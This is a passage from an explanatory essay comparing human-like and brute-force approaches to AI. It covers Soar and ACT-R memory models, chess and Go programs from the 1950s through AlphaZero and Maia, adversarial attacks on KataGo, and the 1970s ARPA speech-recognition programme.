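Soar also reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, or when it has chosen one, such as "fetch the cup", but has no rule for carrying it out. It then breaks that operator into smaller ones, such as finding the cup, going to it and picking it up. Unlike GPS, Soar sets a subgoal only when it lacks the knowledge to continue, and can then use any method it has rules for, including means-ends analysis.

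Chunking only saves conclusions the program could already reach. Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026) criticize both Soar and ACT-R for this limit in *SMTB*, a paper on a program that finds analogies. They describe the learning common in these systems as a way to recombine knowledge and use it faster. That description fits chunking, but Soar has other ways to learn. It can adjust its preferences by reinforcement learning, and its episodic memory, a record of its experiences, may contain facts that its programmers never supplied.

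### How ACT-R remembers

The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour, whereas Soar's main purpose is to build capable agents. Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) shows how this difference affects working memory. Soar's working memory has no size limit. ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers that each hold one fact, and only one rule fires at a time, roughly every 50 milliseconds. An ACT-R model doing a long calculation therefore has to store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later, and it sometimes fails, as people do. Laird thinks Soar's larger working memory makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce how people manage short-term memory.

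ACT-R gives every fact in long-term memory an activation, a number that determines whether and how fast the model can recall it. The main part is base-level activation, which depends on how often and how recently the model has used the fact:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the seconds since each use, and d is the decay rate, which modellers usually set to 0.5. Each use leaves a trace that fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The formula adds up the traces and takes the logarithm.

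Suppose a child has seen the fact 4 + 7 = 11 three times, 100, 25 and 4 seconds ago. If d is 0.5, each trace is 1 divided by the square root of its age, so the traces are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. They add up to 0.8, so B is ln 0.8, or about −0.22.

Two more formulas turn a fact's total activation, A, into the chance of recalling it, P, and the time this takes, T:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

T = F × e^(−A)

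The threshold τ is the activation at which recall succeeds half the time, s is the amount of random noise, and F sets the time scale. With τ = −1, s = 0.4 and F = 0.4 seconds, and assuming for now that A equals B, the child has an 87 per cent chance of recalling the sum, and recall typically takes about half a second. After a minute without practice the chance falls to 40 per cent, and after ten minutes to 6 per cent. When recall fails, the model gives up after F × e^(−τ), which is 1.09 seconds here.

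The question itself also helps recall. Cues such as the 4 and the 7 pass activation to the facts connected with them. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* uses a version in which the cues divide a fixed total equally:

A = B + the sum, over all cues j, of Wⱼ × (S − ln nⱼ)

Wⱼ is the cue's share of the total, S is the maximum strength of a connection, and nⱼ is the number of facts connected to the cue. If two cues split a total of 1 equally, and one of them is connected to three facts instead of one, the activation falls by ½ ln 3, or about 0.55, and recall takes 1.7 times as long. This is how ACT-R explains why people are slower to confirm that "the lawyer is in the park" when they have learned other facts about the lawyer.

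The same equations can describe how children stop counting when they add. A model that adds 7 and 4 by counting up to 11 can store the answer as a fact. With enough use, recalling the fact becomes quicker and more reliable than counting, which fits the difference between how long children and adults take to add.

Activation, the mechanism behind forgetting in ACT-R, can be useful in a machine even though forgetting may look like a human weakness. Laird describes activation as a measure of how likely a fact is to be useful, which is worth knowing in any memory too large to search completely. Soar's designers borrowed the idea from ACT-R for Soar's memory of facts. This is a good example of what hard AI promises, because psychologists had proposed the mechanism to explain people. But it is only one mechanism, and Soar's designers did not also adopt ACT-R's small working memory.

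### Fitting human data

Base-level activation helps to explain more than one of the effects on Newell's list. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and ACT-R modellers have simulated both effects, according to *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026). The last items have fresh traces, and the first items have more traces because people have had more time to repeat them silently. The review also describes ACT-R models of how people learn and understand language. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) extends this work to differences between people in what they read into a remark.

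Soar has fewer such successes, partly because its users have mostly aimed for what *TacAir Soar*, a Middlesex University lecture page, calls "cool AI" rather than for models of particular data. One exception is a model of the Remote Associates Test, in which a person sees three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them, here "cheese". The model searches a large store of word associations for the answer. Laird reports that the best version accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how difficult people found the problems.

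A model can fit the data closely because the modeller adjusted its settings to match. In the example above, the child took half a second to recall 4 + 7. If a real child took a whole second, the modeller could double F. A single recall time therefore cannot test the model, and even a whole set of times is weak evidence if the modeller chose the settings after seeing them. Newell had described a better procedure in 1973. Donald Dansereau had built a model of how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads, and ran a separate small experiment to estimate each of its settings, so he could not adjust them to fit the multiplication times.

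Modellers can also change the architecture. Soar normally uses a new rule as soon as it learns it, while ACT-R has to learn a rule several times before choosing it over older ones. Laird writes that when his group tried to model closely how people learn procedures, they had to alter Soar so that it, too, needed repetition. They deserve credit for changing their theory to fit the data, but if each new experiment needs its own version of Soar, no single theory covers them all.

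The review *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* called Soar an impressive body of research but concluded that it was too loosely specified as a psychological theory and did not survive close testing. The objection is weaker against ACT-R's memory equations, which at least make numerical predictions once someone has fixed the settings. Newell hoped that one program would cover many experiments, and Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, is a very different attempt at the same goal.

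### Algebra tutors and simulated pilots

Anderson's group used their theory to build teaching software called cognitive tutors. An algebra tutor contains production rules for the correct steps and for common mistakes. When a student takes a step, the software looks for rules that would produce it. If a student goes from 3x + 6 = 12 to 3x = 18, the tutor can infer that they added 6 to the right-hand side when they should have subtracted it, and give a suitable hint. It also estimates which rules the student has mastered, and chooses further problems accordingly.

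Researchers at RAND tested one of these courses, Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, in a randomised trial in schools across seven American states. They found no significant benefit in the first year and a modest benefit in high schools in the second year. Because the course included a textbook and new ways of teaching as well as software, the result is weak evidence for or against ACT-R itself. Tutoring is still a natural use for a human-like program, because a tutor needs a model of students' mistakes.

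Soar's largest application was TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises. Its designers wanted it to behave like an expert pilot. Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, describe a version with more than 4,500 rules and 400 operators. They tested it in different aircraft and missions while military experts watched its manoeuvres, its use of weapons and its radio messages. The experts judged these correct if they fitted a plan that a human expert might follow.

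*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* describes TacAir-Soar's biggest test, a 1997 exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours. The program flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft, and had to pursue goals, coordinate with others and respond to new orders in flight.

The experts could see only the program's behaviour, and Jones and Laird admitted that this alone was a weak test of whether it reasoned like a pilot. They argued that the task supplied stronger constraints. The program received roughly the information that a cockpit provides, controlled the aircraft through similar commands, and had to decide just as fast as a pilot. They also found that changes made to save computing time repeatedly made the program more psychologically plausible. This surprising result deserves attention, but Jones and Laird judged the plausibility themselves. A comparison with real pilots'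 mistakes and reaction times would have been more convincing.

TacAir-Soar also resembled an expert system in that its designers wrote its rules from military documents and interviews with experts. It handled radio messages with a large set of templates. These worked between simulated pilots but failed when one of them talked to a human, because real pilots do not stick to the official phrases.

### The Common Model of Cognition

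In 2017, Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, published a "standard model of the mind", an attempt to describe what the leading architectures had in common. Now called the Common Model of Cognition, it draws on Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's later architecture, Sigma.

Laird describes five parts: perception, working memory, a memory for skills, a memory for facts and experiences, and control of movement. Working memory connects the others. About every 50 milliseconds, the skill memory selects one action, which may change working memory, request a fact or start a movement. Planning and language have no separate part and must arise from long sequences of these cycles.

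The designers of these architectures had borrowed from one another for decades, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Evidence from the brain is more useful. Andrea Stocco and colleagues used brain scans of people doing various tasks to compare the Common Model's connections with other possible layouts, and found that the Common Model fitted better. This supports a rough plan of which parts communicate, but it doesn't show what the parts contain, which an engineer would need to know before building anything.

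The plan is too rough to make even Soar and ACT-R interchangeable. Laird writes that nobody can automatically convert a program from one to the other, partly because ACT-R has to keep moving intermediate results in and out of long-term memory, while Soar can leave them where they are.

### Why neither became generally intelligent

Laird himself graded Soar on fifteen abilities that a human-like agent should have, many of them from a list of Newell's. He gave it a "yes" for eight, including real-time behaviour, planning and the use of large stores of knowledge, and a "partial" for five, including language and learning from experience. The two he marked "no" were a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He wrote that after forty years of work on Soar, he still felt that something essential was missing.

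He suspected that the grades were too generous, because a few agents using an ability on a few tasks does not prove that Soar could use it on every task. He thought the most important thing missing was an agent that could start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and make itself competent.

Soar's best attempt at this is Rosie, an agent that learns new tasks from spoken or written instructions. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and sudoku, learning the goal, legal moves and special vocabulary of each. It often needs only one lesson. However, Rosie starts with much built-in knowledge about language and tasks, and Laird admits that it cannot get far without close human guidance. In particular, it cannot form new abstract concepts by itself.

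ACT-R has a similar gap. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* objects that ACT-R's rules describe skills at a high level, using facts and symbols, and do not explain bottom-up learning, such as learning to ride a bicycle. An ACT-R modeller usually writes the rules for each experiment, and the architecture determines how quickly and reliably the model carries them out. This can be a good way to study memory, but a generally intelligent machine would have to do much of the modeller's work itself.

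Turing hoped to avoid this labour by educating a child machine. Soar and ACT-R have something like a child's inborn abilities and several ways to learn, but neither has been given anything like a child's education. It is unclear whether that would be enough. Laird leaves open whether Soar lacks common sense because nobody has given it the knowledge, or because its memories and learning methods could not acquire and use it. If the first explanation is right, a large enough source of knowledge might give Soar common sense.

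### Joining the architectures to language models

Language models are an obvious candidate, since they learn a lot of everyday knowledge from text. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language, and its example is a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines the use of language models to translate ACT-R and Soar models, which has always required an expert in both architectures.

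Both projects address the main limit on Soar and ACT-R, which is that people had to write the rules. Success would show that a language model can help someone who uses an architecture, but not that the architecture makes the language model more capable. Current language models can solve a water-jug puzzle without Soar.

Defenders of architectures answer that a language model normally stops learning when its training ends, so an agent built on one needs somewhere to store what happens to it afterwards. It also needs a way to decide what to recall, what to do next and when to stop. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) traces such mechanisms from Soar and ACT-R into recent agents. It points out that ACT-R handles together three decisions that software agents often separate: what to hold in working memory, how long to spend on recall, and which action is worth taking. Soar's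 agents also learn while they work, and some have run for thirty days without interruption.

This is a good argument for having some fixed structure around a language model. Testing whether a particular structure helps requires running the same model with and without it, on the same tasks and with the same amount of computing. Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *Where Cognition Lives*, using their own small networks rather than Soar or ACT-R. The networks had to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Some problems were worth eight points and the rest one, and the system had a limited number of steps to divide among them.

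The researchers first fed each problem's point value into the part of the network that decided when to stop and trained the whole system, but it did not learn to spend more steps on the valuable problems. They then added an explicit formula that weighed each problem's value and chance of success against the extra computation that more steps would require. The system scored 0.698 of the maximum, up from 0.546 when it considered only difficulty. Part of this gain came from the design of the test, because the system could read each problem's value perfectly and that value was unrelated to the problem's content.

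Other additions did much worse. Letting the network monitor its own progress seemed to raise the score to 0.921, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the researchers read out every system's answers the same way. A control system modelled loosely on the brain's chemical signals did no better overall than an ordinary trained network in the same position. The structure that clearly helped was a calculation of costs and benefits, which the researchers had not copied from people.

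## Chess and Go: human methods, brute force and self-play

Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote a chess program in the 1950s. Chess shows what became of human-like methods more clearly than logic puzzles do, because programs of different designs can play each other. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, and a game lasts about 40 moves on each side. That gives roughly 30⁸⁰ possible games, a number with 119 digits, so no program can examine them all. Designers have to decide which moves a program will examine and how it will evaluate the positions where it stops searching.

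### A few plausible moves

Claude Shannon argued in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a general-purpose computer could play a tolerably good game. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that followed his plan closely. As Newell, Shaw and Simon explain in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (reprinted in 1988), the program tried every sequence of two moves by each side. It scored the final positions by counting pieces and the moves open to them, and chose the move with the best score it could guarantee. It examined about a million positions for each decision.

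Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1958 chess program looked at only a few plausible moves, as people do. *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964) lists the parts of such a program. Move generators suggest moves for standard chess reasons, such as defending an attacked piece. Another rule limits these suggestions, perhaps to the first seven or to moves that do not leave a piece where the opponent can take it. In one position, one of their programs began with five options: three queen moves, a knight move, and no move at all, which let it examine what the opponent might do next.

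The evidence about people came mainly from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. Newell and Simon found no sign that any player considered more than about 100 positions, even in fifteen minutes. Players may not mention every position they consider, but Newell and Simon doubted that the true number could be more than twice that. They concluded that a program searching thousands of positions almost certainly did not work the way people do.

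Selective search could be very effective with the right rule. One program found a checkmate eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. It first tried the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. These moves are the most likely to lead to checkmate, and they keep the search small.

Nobody had an equally good rule for ordinary positions. Marsland and Björnsson (1997), in *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, report that the early selective programs often overlooked good moves and played poorly as a result. For example, a program that rejects every move that leaves a piece open to capture will never consider sacrificing its queen to force checkmate. Searching deeper does not help, because the program has already rejected the sacrifice.

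The imitation that failed was rather thin, because the programs copied how few moves people consider but not how people pick them. De Groot could not tell strong players from weaker ones by how many positions they examined, but he could by showing them a position for a few seconds and asking them to set it up again, which a grandmaster could do perfectly. Newell and Simon added that people go back over the same line of play in more depth, test hypotheses and redefine the problem, while existing chess programs did little or none of this. Hard AI might have worked better with these abilities, but nobody knew how to make a program take in a position as a grandmaster does.

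### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

The alternative was to look at every move and make the search cheaper. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, with higher numbers better for White:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
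| B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth 3 to White, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. White should play A. B could lead to a score of 7, but only if Black makes a mistake. This method is called minimax. At any depth, the program takes the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White chooses.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer but scores seven positions instead of nine. Examining A shows that White can get at least 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B cannot be worth more than 2, and the program can skip the other two replies. It has to score all three replies to C, because only the last one falls below 3.

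If it had happened to try Black's best reply to C first, it would have needed only five. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the formula for this best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had proved. With W moves in every position and a search D turns deep, the smallest possible number of final positions is:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean that D/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. For the table above, W is 3 and D is 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. In chess, W is about 35. A search four turns deep has 1,500,625 final positions, and alpha-beta can examine as few as 2,449 of them. With ideal ordering, a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort. Real programs get part of this benefit by trying captures first, then moves that worked well elsewhere in the search.

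A plausible-move generator and alpha-beta both leave out most of the tree, but alpha-beta leaves out only positions that cannot change the result. Marsland and Björnsson say that Newell, Shaw and Simon's early human-like program already contained a weaker form of alpha-beta. Alpha-beta later replaced human-like search.

### Why Slate and Atkin dropped selective search

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote Chess, the leading chess program of the 1970s. Up to version 3.6, it scored the available moves and explored only the best few. The function that scored the final positions also chose which moves to explore, so one bad score could eliminate a good move before the search could correct the error.

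Chess 3.6 and its predecessors won the first three American computer championships. In passages quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin nevertheless compared the program to a dinosaur and expected its luck to end in a series of humiliating blunders. They were also increasingly dissatisfied with its move generator. In 1973, after a suggestion from Peter Frey, they rewrote the program and "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they described as apparently the more primitive method.

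The new program, Chess 4.0, won that year's championship within months, with little testing. Slate and Atkin record in *Chess 4.5* (reprinted in 1988) that it came second in the first world championship in 1974. It used full-width search and lost there to Chaos, a program that searched selectively. A later version won the world title in 1977. In 1980 Chaos tied for first place with Belle, a full-width program running on special chess hardware, but Belle won the play-off convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge.

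None of these results isolates the effect of selectivity, because Slate and Atkin had rewritten their whole program and Belle had hardware that Chaos lacked. But other programmers came to the same view independently. Cray Blitz, the 1983 world champion, had also started as a selective program, and Marsland reports that the time saved by selective search often did not justify the risk of discarding a good move. He also wrote that chess had discredited everyone who claimed that human thought was superior to mechanical methods, and he was right about the human methods that anyone had managed to program.

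### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997, after an earlier version had lost to him 4–2 the year before. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 chess chips that examined an average of 126 million positions a second during its longer searches in the match. At that rate, it examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, compared with the hundred or so that a person considers. A three-minute search covered every line of play to an average depth of about six moves by each side.

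Deep Blue combined what people often call brute force with a great deal of human chess knowledge. Its chips could recognise about 8,000 features of a position, and its designers set most of the features' values by hand. For example, a rook is worth more on a column without pawns in its way. Deep Blue gave it about half that extra value if the pawn in front might soon capture an enemy pawn and open the column. Campbell and colleagues say that this detail was critical in the second game. They had spent most of the time between the two matches on such judgements, not on making the search deeper. Grandmasters chose its openings, and when these ran out, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games influenced its moves.

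The designers even brought back some selectivity, a human habit, though they used it more cautiously than the programs of the 1950s had. An earlier machine of theirs had lost a correspondence game to a human player, Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead. They responded by making Deep Blue search forcing lines, in which one side has very few good replies, much more deeply than other lines. This usually reduced the search depth elsewhere by about two turns. They kept the full-width search as "insurance" against simple errors, so Deep Blue never ignored the other moves completely.

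Deep Blue was still soft AI. Its designers borrowed human knowledge and one or two human habits, but it did not think like a person, and it could only play chess. To make it play Go, a team would have had to replace its chips, features and opening book. Its victory is therefore poor evidence for general-purpose learning, but it does show that a machine can beat the best human at a task long associated with intelligence without copying how that person thinks.

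### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go was much harder for Deep Blue's approach. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and nobody could write down good enough rules for judging a position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, explains that programs had to learn this from games instead.

The London company DeepMind did this in two stages. Its first program, AlphaGo, learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Silver and colleagues (2016) trained one neural network to choose moves, initially from the moves of human experts, and another to evaluate positions, then combined the two in a tree search. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

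The second stage removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play. It used a single network and repeated this loop:

1. The network looks at the position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A tree search explores the position 1,600 times, following moves that the network recommends or that have led to good forecasts. Each time it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
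3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search visited most often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine who won.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts and its forecasts come closer to the real result. The improved network then plays the next games.

The search chooses which move to explore by adding two numbers:

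Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average forecast so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries in that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second part.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and c is 1. After 100 visits, the search has explored A 69 times with an average forecast of 0.1, and B 31 times with an average of 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.10 = 0.20, and B scores 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39, so the search explores B next. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, a share of 0.75, training moves the network's probability for B up from 0.3 towards 0.75. Next time, the search will explore B earlier and can use more of its visits on the moves that follow it.

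Training does this by reducing a single quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + k‖θ‖²

The first part compares the result, z, with the forecast, v. A forecast of 0.2 in a game that the player went on to win adds 0.8², or 0.64. The second part adds up −π ln p over all the moves, where π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. It is smallest when the two sets agree. The last part, in which k is a small constant, penalizes large values of the network's weights, θ.

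This revives the 1958 approach of focusing on a few plausible moves and improves it in two ways. The program learns from millions of games which moves are plausible, so nobody has to write rules for choosing them. It also does not have to discard a move for good. As the search explores other moves, T grows and raises the neglected move's score, so the search can return to a sacrifice that looked bad at first.

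### The matches

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After three days, it won all 100 games against that version. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network and 40 days of training, beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

DeepMind then used almost the same method for chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, called the result AlphaZero. It passed the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi champion Elmo in less than two, and Lee Sedol's opponent after eight. Those short times depended on 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. The fully trained programs then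 played matches of 100 games each:

| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days) against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) against AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, chess | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero against Elmo, shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero (3 days), Go | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions as it would in a tournament. Even so, AlphaZero's 28 wins without a loss are a large margin between strong chess programs.

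AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's more selective search was arguably more "human-like". The comparison is partly fair because AlphaZero concentrates on promising moves, but the number of positions it examines is still proportionally much closer to Stockfish's than to a person's. In one minute it examines nearly five million, about 900 times fewer than Stockfish and nearly 50,000 times more than the hundred that Newell and Simon allowed a person.

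*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one trained on chess could not play Go. People who know one board game usually find a second easier to learn, but these results do not show that AlphaZero could benefit in the same way. The results do answer Huyck's charge that soft AI's solutions fail to extend to other problems, at least for board games, because DeepMind changed very little between games. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, later cited chess and Go as evidence for favoring general methods over human knowledge.

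### Learning from people or from self-play

DeepMind also tested directly whether human examples helped. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. It predicted the human move 60.4 per cent of the time on games it had not seen, more often than earlier programs. It also predicted the results of professional games better than the self-taught network.

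The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Predicting human moves well turned out to be a different skill from playing Go well. One likely reason is that a network trained to predict human moves also learns to predict human mistakes, and its training doesn't reward moves that no human would play.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on human examples alone when a program can generate its own and score them reliably. It is weaker evidence against combining human examples with self-play. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then improved by self-play, lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero. But Master also used hand-written features that Zero did without, so it is unclear how much the human games contributed to the loss. The experiment also does not test hard AI in its full sense, because the human-trained network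 copied people's moves rather than the thinking that led to them.

Programs that learned by self-play still rediscovered much of what people already knew, since very different learners can arrive at the same moves when those moves help them win. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily for captures, as beginners do. Later it discovered standard corner sequences, and then began choosing new variations over them. AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings.

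AlphaGo Zero could learn things in a very different order from people, though. A "ladder", a simple capturing sequence that may run right across the board, is among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in its training. This is possibly because a person can grasp the repeating pattern and carry it forward in a single thought, while the program had to learn its consequences from many separate positions.

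### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate). In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) replied that such claims were overstated, because the designers had built the rules of the game and a method of tree search into the program. He wanted AI researchers to pay more attention to such innate structure, just as psychologists study what children are born with.

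Silver and colleagues had listed much of this themselves. AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules, which it used to work out the consequences of moves. Its network took the board as a 19-by-19 grid, and its training used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full program scored 5,185, but its network scored only 3,055 without search. Two changes to the earlier AlphaGo's network design, neither of which used extra knowledge of Go, also added about 600 points each.

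The reply to Marcus is that none of this is human knowledge about how to play well. The rules define the task, and a beginner also needs them. Tree search and the network's design, which came from image recognition, both work for many games. AlphaZero didn't use the rotations and reflections, which don't apply to chess. It still won at chess, even though its grid-based network was less suited to it than to Go, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

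Marcus is right that the program did not start from a blank slate, and the ratings show that it would have been far weaker without its search. But the built-in parts were closer to Turing's "little mechanism" than to a copy of an adult player. DeepMind's later program MuZero (2020) removed one of those parts by learning to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules to calculate them. It matched AlphaZero but still relied on tree search.

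Stockfish has changed in a similar way. Its developers added a neural network for judging positions in 2020 and removed the hand-written rules for judging them entirely in version 16.1 (2024), but they kept alpha-beta search. In the strongest programs of both kinds, learning has replaced experts' beliefs about good positions, while people still supply the search method.

Perfect rules and a definite winner are less common outside games, which limits where the method can be used. DeepSeek's language model R1-Zero (2025) is a similar case in mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check the answer.

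### Maia: programs that play like people

A program that always wins is not much use to someone who wants a realistic opponent. Weakening a strong program often makes it alternate between brilliant moves and absurd ones. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues instead trained networks similar to AlphaZero's on games between ordinary players on the website Lichess, with a separate network for each skill level. They called these programs Maia.

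Maia predicted people's moves better than Stockfish or Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Each version did best with players near its own level, which suggests that it had learned that level's typical mistakes, not just a weaker form of good play. This fits the earlier result with Go that training a network to play more like people is different from training it to win.

Maia imitates human behaviour more than human thought. It chooses moves without looking ahead, as few people would in a difficult position. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues addressed this in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2025) with Allie, a program that also learned from human games how long people think. Allie searches for longer in positions where a person would take more time, which helped it closely match the strength of its opponents, from near-beginners to grandmasters.

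Allie's human-like thinking time helps it do its job, but that job is to play like a person. This fits Dix's second reason for making machines human-like, which is that they have to interact with people. That reason is good enough for a training partner, even though Stockfish would easily beat Allie.

### Weaknesses that people do not share

A program with superhuman results against strong opponents can still play badly against unusual ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had also learned by self-play. Their program beat KataGo in nearly every game, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

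Its main trick was to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. An experienced human player would normally notice the danger. Strong players learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat KataGo and other leading programs.

The likely cause is that self-play gives a program little practice with positions that neither side would choose to enter, so its search starts from a bad judgement of them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried several defences, including training against the attacks and using a different type of network, but they could still train new attackers that beat every defended program.

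These defeats give some support to Huyck's complaint about brittleness, even in a game where general-purpose learning has clearly outplayed people. They do not prove that a human-like program would be safer, because people have blind spots too, and nobody has been able to play millions of practice games against one grandmaster to find them. Still, a grandmaster who overlooked a threatened ring of stones could learn from a single defeat, while KataGo needed extensive retraining and remained vulnerable to new versions of the attack.

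## Speech recognition and the Bitter Lesson

Unlike a chess program, which receives the exact position of every piece, a speech recogniser receives a noisy recording in which words run together and pronunciation varies between speakers. In the 1970s many researchers expected a machine to need extensive linguistic knowledge to make sense of such recordings. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that they were wrong. He presents speech recognition, like chess and Go, as evidence that researchers should stop building human knowledge into their programs, but the records of the time only partly support him.

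### The contest of 1971 to 1976

In 1971 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (now DARPA), began a five-year programme on speech. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, list the goals a committee set for the programme. A system should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a very restricted grammar. It should misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences, and take only a few times as long to process a sentence as the speaker took to say it, on a computer running 100 million instructions a second. The committee gave this "a moderate chance of success" by 1976.

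Misheard words did not matter if the system still got the meaning right. Carnegie Mellon University's two systems, for example, answered questions about a collection of documents, and a sentence counted as correct if the system produced the same database query as it would have from a perfect transcript.

One of them, Hearsay-II, divided its knowledge among independent programs. Some classified sounds or combined syllables into words, while others checked the grammar or predicted words that the rest had missed. Each posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard" for the others to build on. This sharing was necessary because, from the sounds alone, Hearsay-II found only about 75 per cent of the words people had spoken, and on average it ranked the right word between fourth and fifth among some 20 competitors.

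The company Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), which answered questions about travel budgets. According to Wolf, one of its developers, HWIM contained knowledge of acoustics, pronunciation, vocabulary, grammar, meaning, the task and the course of a conversation. The System Development Corporation (SDC) entered a system for retrieving data.

Carnegie Mellon's other system, Harpy, used the same grammar as Hearsay-II and the same method of cutting the recording into segments. But its designers, Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy, combined nearly all its knowledge into one network before anyone spoke to it:

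1. A program turned the grammar into a network of words, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
2. It replaced each word with a small network of that word's possible pronunciations.
3. It applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet, as when "did you" becomes "didja".

For 1,011 words, the resulting network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Harpy then only had to find the path that best matched the recording. It used beam search, working from left to right and keeping only the paths that scored nearly as well as the best one so far. It kept few paths when one was clearly ahead, but many when several were close, which slowed it down. It typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the nodes.

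Erman and colleagues reproduce the results from the end of the programme. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows next, so a higher number means a harder task.

| System | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Test sentences | Speakers | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
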